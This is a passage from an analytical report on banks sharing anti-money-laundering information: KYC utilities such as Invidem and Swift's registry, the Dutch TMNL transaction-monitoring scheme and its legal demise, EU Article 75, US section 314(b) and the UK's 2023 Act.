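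Rechecking can still be the sensible choice for each bank. If a recheck costs $300, and accepting a criminal because of a faulty file costs the bank $1 million in fines and repairs, then rechecking pays when the chance of a costly error that the bank would have caught is above 3 in 10,000. A bank needs a lot of experience with a utility before it can be confident that the error rate is lower than that, and a new utility has no track record. So the banks will recheck most during the first years, when the utility has to prove that it saves them money.

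The law requires a bank to have the information, be able to get the documents, and keep control of its contractor, but it doesn't require this full second check. Banks repeat the work because they are unsure how their supervisor will treat an error. Supervisors could address this, while leaving responsibility with the bank, by saying in advance that they would accept a bank verifying one file in ten. The extra work in the example would then fall from 12 hours to an average of 1.2, and the saving would recover to almost 16 hours.

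Defenders of utilities also argue that sharing the collection helps even if every bank rechecks and decides for itself. The table partly supports this. Collection falls from 16 hours to four in both shared versions, and the importer fills in one set of forms. Invidem relied on this argument, since it never offered to take over a bank's judgement. Vixio quoted an estimate from the consultancy Capgemini that sharing records can save firms up to half of their data-collection costs, but added that such calculations are tenuous. In the example, half of the collection work is eight hours out of a total of 40, so even the optimistic figure would save only a fifth before fees and loading.

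The importer gets a good part of this benefit, but the banks pay for the utility. A bank that is easier to deal with might win customers from its rivals, and S&P Global reported that KYC demands were costing banks corporate clients. But a utility open to every bank makes all of them easier to deal with, so none gains an advantage. I doubt many banks would keep paying for long on that basis alone.

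### The other utilities

Banks and data companies had been trying to build KYC utilities for most of the previous decade. The table lists the best-known ones.

| Utility | Owners | Opened | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarient | DTCC, the main US clearing house for securities, and six large banks | 2014 | Thomson Reuters bought it in 2017 |
| kyc.com | Markit, a data company, and Genpact, an outsourcing company | 2014 | Passed to Markit's successors, IHS Markit and then S&P Global |
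| Org ID | Thomson Reuters | About 2014 | Passed to Refinitiv, the company's former financial-data arm, in 2018 |
| Clipeum | A French venture | By about 2020 | No major announcement for two years, according to The Paypers |
| MANSA | The African Export-Import Bank | 2018 | No major announcement for two years, according to The Paypers |
| KYC Registry | Swift | 2014 | More than 3,000 banks used it by 2019 |

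A KYC utility that has gone quiet has not necessarily closed. When The Paypers' interviewer asked about the lack of news from Clipeum, Clarient and MANSA, Bornstein declined to speak for them. Asked why such attempts fall short, she distinguished established failures from initiatives that have "not yet been proven successful". That distinction is fair to a young company, but it also means a utility may never be counted as a failure if its owners are willing to keep waiting.

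Clarient, kyc.com and Org ID opened at about the same time and sought business from many of the same large banks. An investment fund whose banks had chosen different utilities might have had to file its documents with all three, repeating the kind of work the utilities were meant to reduce. A bank that subscribed to only one would lack the documents of clients who had filed only with the others. Thomson Reuters's purchase of Clarient reduced the number of rivals, but no buyer could make the whole market use one service.

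McKinsey blamed earlier failures on weak commitment and oversight by banks, overambitious designs and privacy concerns. McKinsey partner Matthew Steinert told S&P Global that banks need to invest from the start, or their interest can be completely different a year later. Invidem followed that advice closely. Its six owners invested equally, wrote the standard themselves and kept the scope to corporate customers, but Swedbank's stake still ended up worthless. Clarient also had banks among its owners. Early commitment may be necessary, but it did not keep the Nordic banks funding Invidem.

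### Why Swift's registry lasted

Swift's registry serves correspondent banking, in which banks hold accounts for one another to move money abroad. Each bank has to check the others much as it would check a corporate customer. A bank with 200 correspondents might therefore answer 200 sets of questions about its owners, licences and controls. With the registry, it uploads one file and lets the others read it.

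If n banks need the same file, sharing it removes n − 1 rounds of collection. That is three rounds for the importer with four banks and 199 for the bank with 200 correspondents. At that scale, sharing saves a lot of collection work even if every bank that receives the file rechecks it.

In a utility for ordinary companies, far fewer banks use each file. If, for example, 60 of 100 companies use one bank, 30 use two and 10 use four, their banks collect 160 files in total. A utility would collect 100, removing 60 rounds of collection. But only one bank would use each of 60 of those files, so sharing them saves nothing. Nordic companies may well use more banks than this, but few can use anything like 200. The figures support Standard Chartered's suggestion that specialised utilities make more sense than general ones.

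The registry also avoids free riding. Each bank uploads information about itself and wants other banks to read it, because they may otherwise refuse to open accounts for that bank. No bank has to pay to collect facts about a customer for a rival's benefit, and each bank consents to sharing its own data.

A bank that uses a file in Swift's registry must still assess the other bank and take responsibility for the result, just as Invidem's clients had to. This responsibility alone therefore cannot have stalled Invidem, but it is a bigger obstacle when few banks use each file, because sharing the collection work then saves too little to make up for a second check.

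The registry may have survived without paying for itself. Swift already had the members and the network, and its main business is payment messages, so it could cover a small loss for years. A company that does only KYC has no other business to cover its losses.

### Were these ordinary failed IT projects?

The difficulty of getting several organisations to build one complicated system by committee may be enough to explain these cases, without liability or free riding. Such projects often run late, cost too much and disappoint the people who ordered them. Invidem's missed dates and late discoveries fit that description, as does ABS's remark, quoted by Vixio, that work on the Singapore utility was "much more technically demanding" than a quick look would suggest.

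Swedbank's accounts allow a rough test, because the bank part-owns several other shared companies. One is P27, a venture to build a common payment platform for the Nordic region, which had no shared customer file for banks to recheck. P27 also did badly. Swedbank owned a sixth of it, had paid 277 million kronor for a stake now worth 120 million, and bore 32 million of its losses in 2023.

Swedbank also owns parts of four companies that made a profit in 2023: Bankomat, which runs cash machines, Getswish, which runs the mobile payment service Swish, and the companies behind Sweden's BankID electronic identification and its Bankgiro payment system. Competing banks can evidently build and share technology for suitable tasks.

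The four profitable companies are largely national, while Invidem and P27 each tried to serve several countries with different rules and systems. This supports the view that ambition was the problem. But a bank also remains responsible for a customer file for years, whereas nobody needs to check a Swish payment again once it has arrived. Invidem faced both difficulties and P27 only the cross-border one, so P27's losses suggest that the cross-border design was part of the problem, although two loss-making ventures are too few to measure its effect.

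The timing of Invidem's trouble suggests weak demand more than a broken system. A typical failed IT project never works, or works so late that nobody wants it. Invidem opened about a year late, during a pandemic, but by Millde's account it worked, and its owners cut their funding after that. The project could still have failed by costing too much per file, but the public record doesn't include that figure.

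Both explanations can be true. In the break-even condition from the Singapore case, rechecking reduces what the banks save, and an ambitious design raises what they spend. A utility can survive either problem if the other is small. Invidem's founders chose a design that needed large savings, but the law and the number of readers kept the savings modest.

The table of utilities is not a reliable basis for estimating a failure rate. Companies often announce a new service but rarely announce its closure, and the table would omit both two banks that quietly share files without trouble and a scheme that its founders dropped after a few meetings. The surviving utilities may also have chosen easier work, as Swift did by starting with the files that the most banks wanted. Most explanations of why utilities succeeded or failed come from people with an interest in the outcome, such as consultants who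 advise on the next utility or executives who run the current one. Singapore's regulator and banks are unusual in having publicly explained why they stopped, so their account probably gets more weight in discussions of KYC utilities than one abandoned project deserves.

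## Joint transaction monitoring in the Netherlands, and the law that ended it

While the Nordic banks were building a store of customer files, five Dutch banks began to pool payment records, which are more intrusive to share. ING, Rabobank, ABN AMRO, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020. In November 2023 it still had all five owners and was inviting other banks to join, according to AML Intelligence's *Dutch financial crime coalition TMNL is opening up membership to more banks* (2023). In July 2024 the owners decided to wind it down.

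The banks built the joint monitoring system while waiting for a law that would fully permit it, but parliament never passed that law. As far as the public record shows, neither cost nor technology was the reason the monitoring ended.

### A year of payments and a cocaine route

In September 2018 ING paid €775 million to settle a criminal case over years of failing to check who owned accounts and to monitor payments properly. The law firm Ropes & Gray attributes the creation of TMNL to pressure from such fines and to round tables that the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), held in 2017 and 2018.

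The five banks began a feasibility study that December. Nine months later they pooled a year of their payments on a system that one of them hosted. Couvée (2020) reported in *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* that the analysis turned up criminal schemes the banks had not known about, including cocaine smuggling through companies that import fruit and vegetables from Latin America. Fruit importers regularly pay Latin American growers, so an importer's own bank has little reason to question another such payment.

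The banks had to put tens of millions of euros into TMNL, which got its own office, staff and computer system. They kept their own monitoring running alongside it, so at first TMNL saved them nothing. A bank that fears the next fine may pay for better detection without expecting any saving, and ING's fine was many times TMNL's likely cost. Singapore's banks, by contrast, shelved their KYC utility because it would have cost more than it saved. Jeroen Rijpkema, who managed the Dutch project at the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), also hoped TMNL could take over some or all of the banks' own screening if parliament changed the law.

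### How a payment became an alert

The five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*, but TMNL monitored only some of them. It started with companies' accounts and was still monitoring only corporate clients in March 2024, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *This means new European law for 'progressive' money laundering approach* (2024). The banks wanted to add private customers once the law allowed it.

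Suppose the furniture importer from the earlier sections, again a front for a fraud gang, has accounts at four of the five banks. Each bank regularly sends TMNL its corporate clients' payment records, which it first pseudonymises by replacing names and account numbers with codes. To follow money from one bank to the next, TMNL needs the same account to have the same code in every bank's records. It can then link the payments without knowing whose they are, and only the customer's own bank can turn the code back into a name.

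TMNL then searches the combined records. In 2020 its designers described a common set of rules and scenarios, such as large cash deposits and withdrawals or frequent transfers to countries prone to illicit finance. Mark Hanhart, a compliance head at ABN AMRO, told Couvée that the system would start about 80% rules-based and rely more on statistical models within a year and a half. The models were meant to recognise known laundering techniques and detect networks that nobody had described before. In the importer's case, they would look for something like €300,000 crossing four banks in four days and then leaving the country.

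If TMNL finds the pattern, it alerts every bank in the chain, but each bank learns only about its own customer. Bank B, which had seen a company moving money between its own accounts, now has a reason to open the importer's file. It investigates alone, using information TMNL never had, and decides whether to report the importer to the Dutch financial intelligence unit. Dutch banks must report unusual transactions, and the unit decides which are suspicious.

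Ropes & Gray identified a problem with this step before TMNL had sent any alerts. If TMNL tells bank B only that Tuesday's transfer looks odd, the bank still sees an ordinary transfer and has nothing to investigate. If TMNL describes the whole chain, it reveals information about other banks' customers. TMNL had to choose a level of detail between the two, and every extra detail weakened the promise that banks would not see one another's data.

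The banks also planned not to tell TMNL how their investigations ended, to comply with EU privacy rules and avoid tipping off suspects. If they kept to that plan, TMNL had to improve its models largely without knowing which alerts had been right. The plan protected customers, but it may have made the models much less accurate. In BIS's Hertha simulation, the payment operator's models did far worse without confirmed cases to learn from.

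### What the pilot found

The clearest published result comes from a 2021 pilot in which TMNL and the financial intelligence unit looked for underground banking, the movement of money through informal brokers outside the regulated system. The pilot produced about 275 alerts, and nearly 95% of them proved worth investigating. The *Advies Afdeling advisering Raad van State en nader rapport* (2022), a document of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, reports these figures along with official criticism of the banks' plans and the finance minister's replies.

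Most alerts from ordinary monitoring, by contrast, are false. But the pilot looked for one kind of crime, with help from the agency that knows most about it, and that should produce fewer false alarms than a general search. The intelligence unit and the banking association, which reported the result, both had a stake in it. "Worth investigating" is also a much lower bar than a conviction, and a high share of good alerts doesn't show how many networks the search missed.

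Still, one small pilot produced about 260 good leads, which is more than most shared schemes can show. TMNL worked in the sense that pooled payments yielded leads, but it is much less clear how well it worked as a routine service.

### Two barriers and a bill

Dutch law blocked the full plan in two ways. It did not permit banks to pool their transactions for joint monitoring, and it barred them from outsourcing the monitoring of customers and payments. In December 2019, seven months before the banks founded TMNL, the government consulted on a bill to remove both barriers.

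The banks went ahead on a narrow reading of the existing law. In 2023, DNB consulted on draft guidance that repeated that a bank must monitor transactions itself. TMNL's *Consultation response document* (2023) replied that each bank designed its own process, approved the analytical tools and decided what to do about alerts. TMNL only developed the tools, generated the alerts and ran the technology, which it argued did not amount to outsourcing.

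That argument is weaker than it looks, because the software that generates alerts determines which payments a person examines. The banks had a better argument, because each still ran its own monitoring in full and TMNL's work only supplemented what the law required.

DNB never became a partner in TMNL but supported it and shared knowledge with it, according to a DNB passage that the campaign group Human Rights in Finance quoted back to the bank. The group had a legal opinion calling the arrangement a criminal offence, and it urged DNB to halt TMNL. After the owners stopped voluntarily, DNB saw no further need to enforce the ban, a position that the group's chairman, Simon Lelieveldt, compared to letting a speeding driver off because the car has now stopped. L33tz reported in *Human Rights in Finance Sues Dutch Central Bank Over AML* that the group sued DNB in Rotterdam.

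The banks kept building while the bill ran into trouble:

| Date | The scheme | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Banks test the idea on a year of payments | Government consults on a bill to permit it |
| March 2020 | | Privacy regulator advises against the bill |
| July 2020 | Five banks found TMNL | |
| January 2021 | | Council of State advises dropping joint monitoring |
| 2021 | Pilot yields about 275 alerts | |
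| October 2022 | | Government sends a revised bill to parliament |
| November 2023 | TMNL opens to other banks | |
| June 2024 | | Government deletes joint monitoring from the bill |
| July 2024 | Banks decide to wind TMNL down | EU regulation enters into force |

### The case against scanning everyone

The privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2020), found the intrusion the bill allowed out of proportion to its aim, and told the government not to proceed unless it resolved the objection. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, reached a similar view ten months later.

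Both applied the principle of proportionality. Under European human rights law, a measure that intrudes on private life must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim and go no further than the aim justifies. The Council did not dispute the aim, but objected that the banks would pool the records of about 35 million clients, almost every person and business in the country, including those with no unusual payments. It cited judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice had rejected the bulk collection of communications data for the same reason.

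Payments can be as revealing as phone records. The Council gave as examples medical bills, criminal fines, dues to political parties and trade unions, and visits to casinos, cannabis cafés and sex clubs. It also worried about people the system flagged by mistake, since someone without access to a bank can hardly work, do business or pay tax. Dutch law already let banks put fraudsters on a blacklist, and the same bill would have allowed another blacklist for money-laundering risks.

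The Council also did not think the government had shown that joint monitoring was necessary. The government had left that judgement to the banks, arguing that they knew their customers best. In early 2020 DNB had found outdated computer systems, poor data management and too few qualified staff at banks, so they might have improved a lot by doing their existing monitoring properly. Launderers could move to banks outside the scheme. The financial intelligence unit already lacked the capacity to process the reports it received, so better alerts would help little unless someone followed them up.

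Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, also argued that the state was handing its own tasks to private firms that were unsuited to the work and had to weigh the risk of heavy penalties against their customers' privacy. Police who want someone's bank records need legal authority and answer to a court, while a bank that closes an account because of an alert usually has to satisfy only its supervisor.

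The public debate sometimes confused what TMNL did with what the bill would have let it do. IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'* (2022) quotes the regulator's warnings of "unprecedented mass surveillance" and a "banking dragnet", which were about the bill. TMNL monitored companies, but a company's records include the people it pays and the people who pay it, and the Council noted that the right to privacy also covers business data.

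### The case for seeing the whole network

The finance minister replied that the banks already held these records and already had to monitor them. Customers would face the same scrutiny as before, except that the software would analyze payments at five banks together. The minister argued that keeping the records separate helps criminals who deliberately spread their money over several banks.

The Council had objected that the pool would include customers with no unusual payments. According to the minister, nobody can sort payments in advance, because a laundering network consists of transactions that individually look normal. In the importer's case, an advance filter would discard bank B's record of an ordinary transfer, and without that record the chain of payments could not be traced.

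The minister also expected joint analysis to improve the quality of reports without increasing their number, since a wider view of transactions can dispel suspicion about a payment as well as raise it. Innocent customers might then have to answer fewer questions from their banks.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether pooling lawfully held data is a new intrusion, and about how much extra crime a bank must catch to justify it. The Hertha results partly support both sides. Network-wide analysis helped banks find only slightly more criminal accounts, a modest gain for putting a whole country's payments in one place. But it did so with very few data points about each customer, which suggests that a less intrusive design might keep much of the benefit.

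The government revised the bill to keep private customers' payments below €100 out of the pool, along with most details of private individuals in small payments to and from businesses. The NVB estimated that this would exclude 60–70% of private customers' transaction data but only about 5% of all transactions, presumably because most small private payments have a business at the other end. The revised bill also required encryption and pseudonymisation, banned decisions made by software alone, left the duty to report with each bank, and provided for an independent evaluation after four years.

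The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens welcomed the improvements but told parliament that its main objections still stood. The lower house then declared the bill controversial, which in the Netherlands means postponing it, usually until a new government is in place.

### How Brussels settled it

Meanwhile, the EU was negotiating the regulation that will replace most national anti-money-laundering rules. The member states had agreed among themselves that each country could decide whether to allow joint facilities like TMNL. The European Parliament rejected this because it wanted one set of rules. The European Commission feared that financial firms would move to whichever country gave them the widest powers. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024), the finance minister, Steven van Weyenberg, told MPs that the Netherlands was the only member state that had expressly insisted on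 keeping the option.

The negotiators replaced the option with a single rule on "partnerships for information sharing", Article 75 of the European Union's regulation. It lets partners share a customer's identity and owners, the purpose of the account, the source of the money, transactions, the bank's risk analysis, and its suspicions, if the financial intelligence unit that received the report of those suspicions agrees.

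The main limit concerns whose information the members may share. They may exchange it only about customers in three groups:

- customers whose behaviour or transactions match a higher risk identified in the official EU or national risk assessments
- customers in situations for which the regulation already demands extra checks, such as links to high-risk countries or prominent public office
- customers about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether they are high-risk

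Banks must notify their supervisors before a partnership starts. The supervisors check that the partnership has the required safeguards and has assessed its effect on data protection, consulting the privacy authorities where relevant. Once the partnership is running, its members must record every exchange. They may share the output of machine-learning systems only if people adequately oversee those systems. No bank may rely solely on the information it receives through the partnership.

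TMNL could have met most of these conditions. It used coded data, its banks made their own decisions, and it planned regular independent audits. But it could not meet the limit on which customers can be covered, because it pooled the payments of every corporate client regardless of risk. Under Article 75, bank A has to become concerned about the importer before it can ask bank B about it. A partnership can trace payments from a suspect, but it can't search everyone's payments for suspects no bank has noticed. The wording of the third group leaves some room for wider sharing, since a bank could argue that it needs more information about a great many customers, but how much room depends on regulators.

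Van Weyenberg told MPs that TMNL could continue if it met all the requirements, but in June 2024 he deleted joint monitoring from the Dutch bill. The Tweede Kamer's *Nota van wijziging* (2024) explains that the regulation left little or no room for national rules on the subject, and that a rewritten version would have applied only until the summer of 2027. The surviving part of the bill, a ban on cash payments for goods of €3,000 or more, was more urgent because missing its deadline could have cost the Netherlands up to €600 million in EU recovery money.

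According to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, the banks concluded a few weeks later that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation. The regulation does not apply until 10 July 2027, so it did not yet forbid anything in 2024. But the banks had lost the Dutch statute that was supposed to give TMNL a firm legal basis, and the outsourcing ban remained in force. To continue, they would have had to pay for up to three more years of a service that campaigners called criminal and that would then have had to change fundamentally.

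### Building before the law

TMNL avoided several problems that had held back other schemes. Its owners did not expect quick savings, so they had no reason to leave when savings failed to appear. Each bank remained responsible for its own decisions, as the reliance rules also require, but this did not make banks repeat each other's checks, because TMNL gave them additional alerts. Free riding was difficult because every member routinely sent its payment records. However, TMNL lacked the legal basis that Singapore's parliament gave COSMIC before that platform opened.

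Starting TMNL before the law was in place was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. In 2020 the banks had government support, a sympathetic central bank and a bill on the way, and they were under pressure to show that they were fixing their failures. Critics also wanted evidence that joint monitoring was necessary, and the best evidence came from doing it. The minister defended the bill by citing the pilot's 275 alerts, evidence he would not have had without TMNL.

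But a test on one year of data can supply that evidence at a fraction of the cost of a permanent company, and the banks had already run such a test in 2019. After that, they were relying on two legislatures. If, for illustration, the Dutch bill had a 70% chance of passing and EU law had an independent 70% chance of leaving room for it, the chance of both was 49%. A bank that considered only the Dutch bill would have put the odds at 70%. The EU risk was hard to see in 2020, but the Commission proposed its regulation in 2021, and the Dutch government still sent its own bill to parliament more than a year later. Van Weyenberg later conceded that the government might have chosen differently had it known the outcome.

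### What has followed

Dutch banks have gone back to monitoring payments mainly on their own, with better software. Boffa reported in *Dutch Banking Association (NVB) urges lenders to embrace AI for transaction monitoring* that the NVB has urged them to replace fixed thresholds with machine learning. The NVB's *NextGen poortwachters* proposes a new approach that would bother honest customers less, and concedes that the present controls lead to too few arrests and seizures. DNB's *Integrity supervision in focus 2025* mentions several bank-led joint initiatives in which DNB is involved, so cooperation has not ended.

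Each bank is still responsible for its own monitoring failures. In July 2026 DNB fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for serious shortcomings in monitoring some of its high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024 (DNB, 2026). TMNL was running for most of that period, but its alerts could not make up for a bank's failure to monitor customers it already knew were risky.

The new EU rules also remove the other old barrier. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) explains that banks may outsource transaction monitoring from July 2027, but remain liable and must still set the criteria for detecting suspicious payments themselves. Several banks could therefore hire the same company to screen their payments, if it keeps each bank's records separate. Combining the records remains subject to Article 75.

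The scope of Article 75 is still undecided. On 1 July 2026 the EDPB, the EU's board of data-protection regulators, and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority announced that they would write joint guidelines on it. They plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027, and the article applies from 10 July 2027. Banks that want a partnership ready on that date will probably have to start building it before they see the final guidelines.

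## Legal protection without a duty to share: section 314(b) in the US and the UK's 2023 Act

Dutch banks pooled their payment data while waiting for a law that was never passed. In the US, a law has protected banks that share information about suspected money laundering with one another since 2001, and a similar UK law has been in force since January 2024. Neither law requires firms to share anything, so both are tests of whether legal clarity is enough to make sharing common.

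### How a US bank shares a suspicion

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 314 created two programmes, which the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, launched in September 2002. Section 314(a) requires firms to search their records for people whom law enforcement suspects of terrorism or money laundering, while section 314(b) lets firms share their own suspicions with one another. Firms that share under 314(b) are protected from liability if they meet set conditions, an arrangement known as a safe harbour.

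Suppose the furniture importer has its four accounts in the US, and bank A wants to ask bank B where the money goes next. A federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, sets the conditions, starting with who is eligible. Firms that must run an AML programme can take part, including banks, casinos, insurers, stockbrokers and money services businesses (companies that transfer money or exchange currency). Associations made up entirely of such firms can too. Under FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), an outside company, such as a compliance-software firm, can set up and run an association, so US banks could probably start something like COSMIC without a new statute.

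Each bank must then send FinCEN a notice, which lasts for one year, and bank A must take reasonable steps to check that bank B has sent one. Bank A may then name the importer, describe the payments it suspects and ask what bank B knows. Bank B may use what it learns only to identify and report crime, to decide whether to keep the account or carry out a transaction, or to meet its other AML duties, and it must keep the information confidential.

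In return, neither bank is liable to the importer for sharing the information or for failing to tell the importer about it. A bank loses this protection to the extent that it breaks the conditions. If bank A lets its notice lapse and writes to bank B a week later, the letter isn't protected. If bank B uses the letter to offer the importer a cheaper loan, it loses its own protection. The wording also covers only the sharing, not what a bank does next, such as closing an innocent customer's account.

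Suspicious activity reports are still confidential, so bank A may describe the payments but may not reveal that it has reported the importer, unless the two banks are filing a joint report. If bank A's letter makes bank B suspicious too, bank B must file a report, so a warning can create more work for the recipient. Bank B is not legally required to answer the letter.

### What FinCEN has clarified

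FinCEN has explained the scope of the safe harbour several times since 2009. Under its 2020 fact sheet, that scope was already broad. A bank needed only a reasonable basis to believe that the information it shared related to activity that might involve money laundering or terrorism. It did not have to trace criminal proceeds or reach a firm conclusion. It could share personal details, camera footage and internet addresses, and could do so by phone.

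On 12 June 2026 FinCEN replaced that document with one that explicitly covers suspected fraud. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that banks may share information in real time and may warn a bank that has no known link to the suspect, but may share with a foreign firm only if it is subject to US AML programme rules and has registered. The condition on foreign firms builds on guidance from September 2025. In July the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller US banks, repeated the point about fraud to the banks it supervises, according to Sidley's *Beyond AML*.

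The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2020 fact sheet already listed fraud among the crimes whose proceeds banks could discuss. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a federal bank regulator, called the new version "largely consistent" with FinCEN's earlier view. He noted that no court has tested the safe harbour, that the statute mentions money laundering and terrorist financing but not fraud, and that a customer can always sue. Even a bank that expects to win has to pay for lawyers. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, thought the explicit list of permitted data would reassure hesitant banks. The Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, welcomed the guidance but asked Congress to put the protection into law, because a later administration could rewrite a fact sheet.

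### From registering to sharing

FinCEN publishes the number of firms registered under section 314(b) and the number of suspicious activity reports that mention the scheme. It does not publish a count of the exchanges, which banks make privately. The table combines the annual figures from FinCEN (2024), FinCEN (2025) and FinCEN's review of the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

| Fiscal year | Registered firms | Firms whose reports mention 314(b) | Reports that mention 314(b) | Share of all reports |
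|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,790 | 1,300 | 26,400 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 7,200 | 1,690 | 65,480 | 1.4% |

Registration grew slowly. About 4,000 firms had taken part by December 2012, ten years after the launch, and about 5,500 three years later, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017). FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* reports over 7,000 by the end of 2019, and the number has risen and fallen since.

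FinCEN's annual figures do not include the number of eligible firms, so the best available comparison is with the compulsory programme under section 314(a). In 2012 the voluntary programme had 18% as many firms as the compulsory one. In fiscal 2025 it had 52% as many (7,200 against 13,887), but much of that increase came from the compulsory programme shrinking from more than 22,000 firms. The 2025 voluntary registrations equal about a third of the compulsory programme's 2012 total.

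Fewer than a quarter of the firms registered under section 314(b) mentioned it in a suspicious activity report in 2025. This figure understates sharing, because FinCEN encourages firms to mention section 314(b) but does not require them to, and sharing that clears a customer leads to no report. Small firms also file few reports. A bank that files 30 a year and mentions section 314(b) at the national rate of 1.4% would do so about once every two and a half years. Some of the 5,500 firms that did not mention it may therefore be sharing as willingly as the rest.

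The strongest sign that use is increasing is the number of reports, which grew about two and a half times in two years. Between 2024 and 2025 it rose by 36% while the number of firms filing them stayed the same, so the average per firm went from 28 to 39. The increase seems to come more from existing users making greater use of the programme than from new firms joining. Large banks probably account for much of this, since ten firms filed about 45% of all US suspicious activity reports in 2024. Money services businesses filed about a quarter of all reports in 2025, yet only 380 of them had registered, although some of those may be very large.

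The timing doesn't fit the idea that legal clarity drives sharing. According to FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting*, the number of firms mentioning the scheme rose from 1,033 in 2018 to 1,523 in 2020, before FinCEN issued its generous fact sheet that December. By fiscal 2023 it had fallen to 1,300. Reports then grew sharply while the same fact sheet remained in force. Rising fraud may explain some of that growth, as consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, up from about $12 billion a year earlier. The figures end too early to capture any effect of the June 2026 guidance.

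### Why firms hold back

The inspector general's audit is the main official review of the problem. Bank regulators told the auditors that some firms did not fully understand the scheme even after FinCEN's 2009 guidance. Firms worried about meeting the exact terms of the safe harbour and about breaking financial privacy laws. Some small banks wrongly believed that registered firms always had to share, which would make registering look like a commitment to unpaid work. Some firms also feared that a rival would use the information to lure away a good customer. The regulation forbids this, but a bank would find it hard to prove why a customer left.

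This evidence is old and second-hand. The auditors did most of their interviews in 2012 and 2013, and they asked the regulators rather than the banks. They also noted that FinCEN asked law enforcement agencies how useful the compulsory programme was but did not ask firms how useful section 314(b) was.

More recent complaints come from companies that sell compliance software and would profit if banks shared more. Abrigo lists unanswered requests to other firms and delays to a bank's own reporting while it waits for a reply. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, argues in *FinCEN's new 314(b) guidance* that sharing takes money and staff time, while managers already face long lists of mandatory work backed by penalties. Neither company offers data, but their account fits the incentives banks face.

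Suppose bank B's staff spend two hours, at a cost of $150, answering bank A's letter, and the answer saves bank A $500 of investigation. Together the banks gain $350, but bank B loses $150. Bank B may still answer if it expects to need bank A's help next month. Two large banks with thousands of customers in common will write to each other often, so each has a reason to reply. A small bank that writes twice a year can offer little in return, and it has no legal right to an answer. This could explain why use has grown among existing participants without spreading to more firms.

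Better legal protection would not change that calculation, because bank B's loss is staff time. Some private fraud databases deal with this by requiring members to contribute in return for access, but a firm registered under section 314(b) may ask questions for years without answering any.

### What the UK's 2023 Act protects

UK banks have a duty of confidentiality to their customers. In the 1924 case *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England*, the court allowed four exceptions: legal compulsion, a public duty, the bank's own interests and the customer's consent. Banks were unsure whether warning a rival about a suspect fell under any of them. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 removes this doubt for firms subject to AML rules. When they share information under the Act's conditions to prevent, detect or investigate economic crime, they do not breach confidentiality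 and the customer cannot sue them for damages.

Macfarlanes' *Data sharing under ECCTA* explains that the Act offers two ways to share. One is direct sharing, from one firm to another. If bank A believes that bank B holds useful information about the importer, bank A may ask for it, and bank B may answer. Bank A may also warn bank B without being asked, but only if it has acted against the importer over concerns about economic crime, such as by closing the account or refusing a loan, or would have done so. A US bank needs only a suspicion to send the same warning.

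Indirect sharing goes through an intermediary, such as a shared database. It covers only warnings, and only certain firms may use it, including banks, payment companies, cryptoasset firms and large law and accountancy firms. A consortium would gain most from this route, because one warning could reach all its members.

The Act leaves several risks in place. A bank that shares more than necessary can still break data-protection law, though a 2025 law has reduced this risk by recognising crime prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data. The 2023 Act does not cover sharing with firms abroad or sharing legally privileged information. It also does not protect phone companies, online marketplaces or social networks, which often see a scam before any bank does. Comms Council UK, a telecoms trade body, told the government that its members generally fall outside the protection.

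### Two years of use

The Act's sharing provisions took effect on 15 January 2024, but the government published its guidance, *Information sharing measures in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024), only that October. The best evidence on their use is the Home Office's *Economic crime information sharing* (2026), a call for evidence that ran from March to May 2026. Officials had heard that firms were using direct sharing more, especially for warnings, as they got to know the law, but that use of indirect sharing remained low. The Home Office called this feedback anecdotal and gave no figures on sharing, though it did report that UK firms filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the 2025 reporting year.

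The Home Office also described a "culture of caution" in which firms feared lawsuits, regulators and reputational damage even when the law let them share. Firms disagreed about which formats and channels to use. Macfarlanes, which advises such firms, thought the mechanics fairly simple, but found that the Act gives firms that have not yet shared no particular incentive to start.

Since 2017, an earlier UK law has let firms exchange information before deciding whether to report a suspicion, and then file a joint report, known as a "Super SAR". But they must notify the National Crime Agency, the UK's organised-crime police, before they share. The Home Office understands that firms rarely use the scheme, mainly because of that requirement. FinCEN asks for only one notice a year, which covers any number of exchanges.

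### Sharing by choice and by duty

Sections 314(a) and 314(b) began in the same month under the same bureau, but only 314(a) is compulsory. In fiscal 2025 law enforcement agencies sent 1,065 section 314(a) requests about 6,883 suspects, and firms returned 64,259 matches, about nine for each suspect. Investigators told the inspector general that the replies almost always arrived within the two-week limit.

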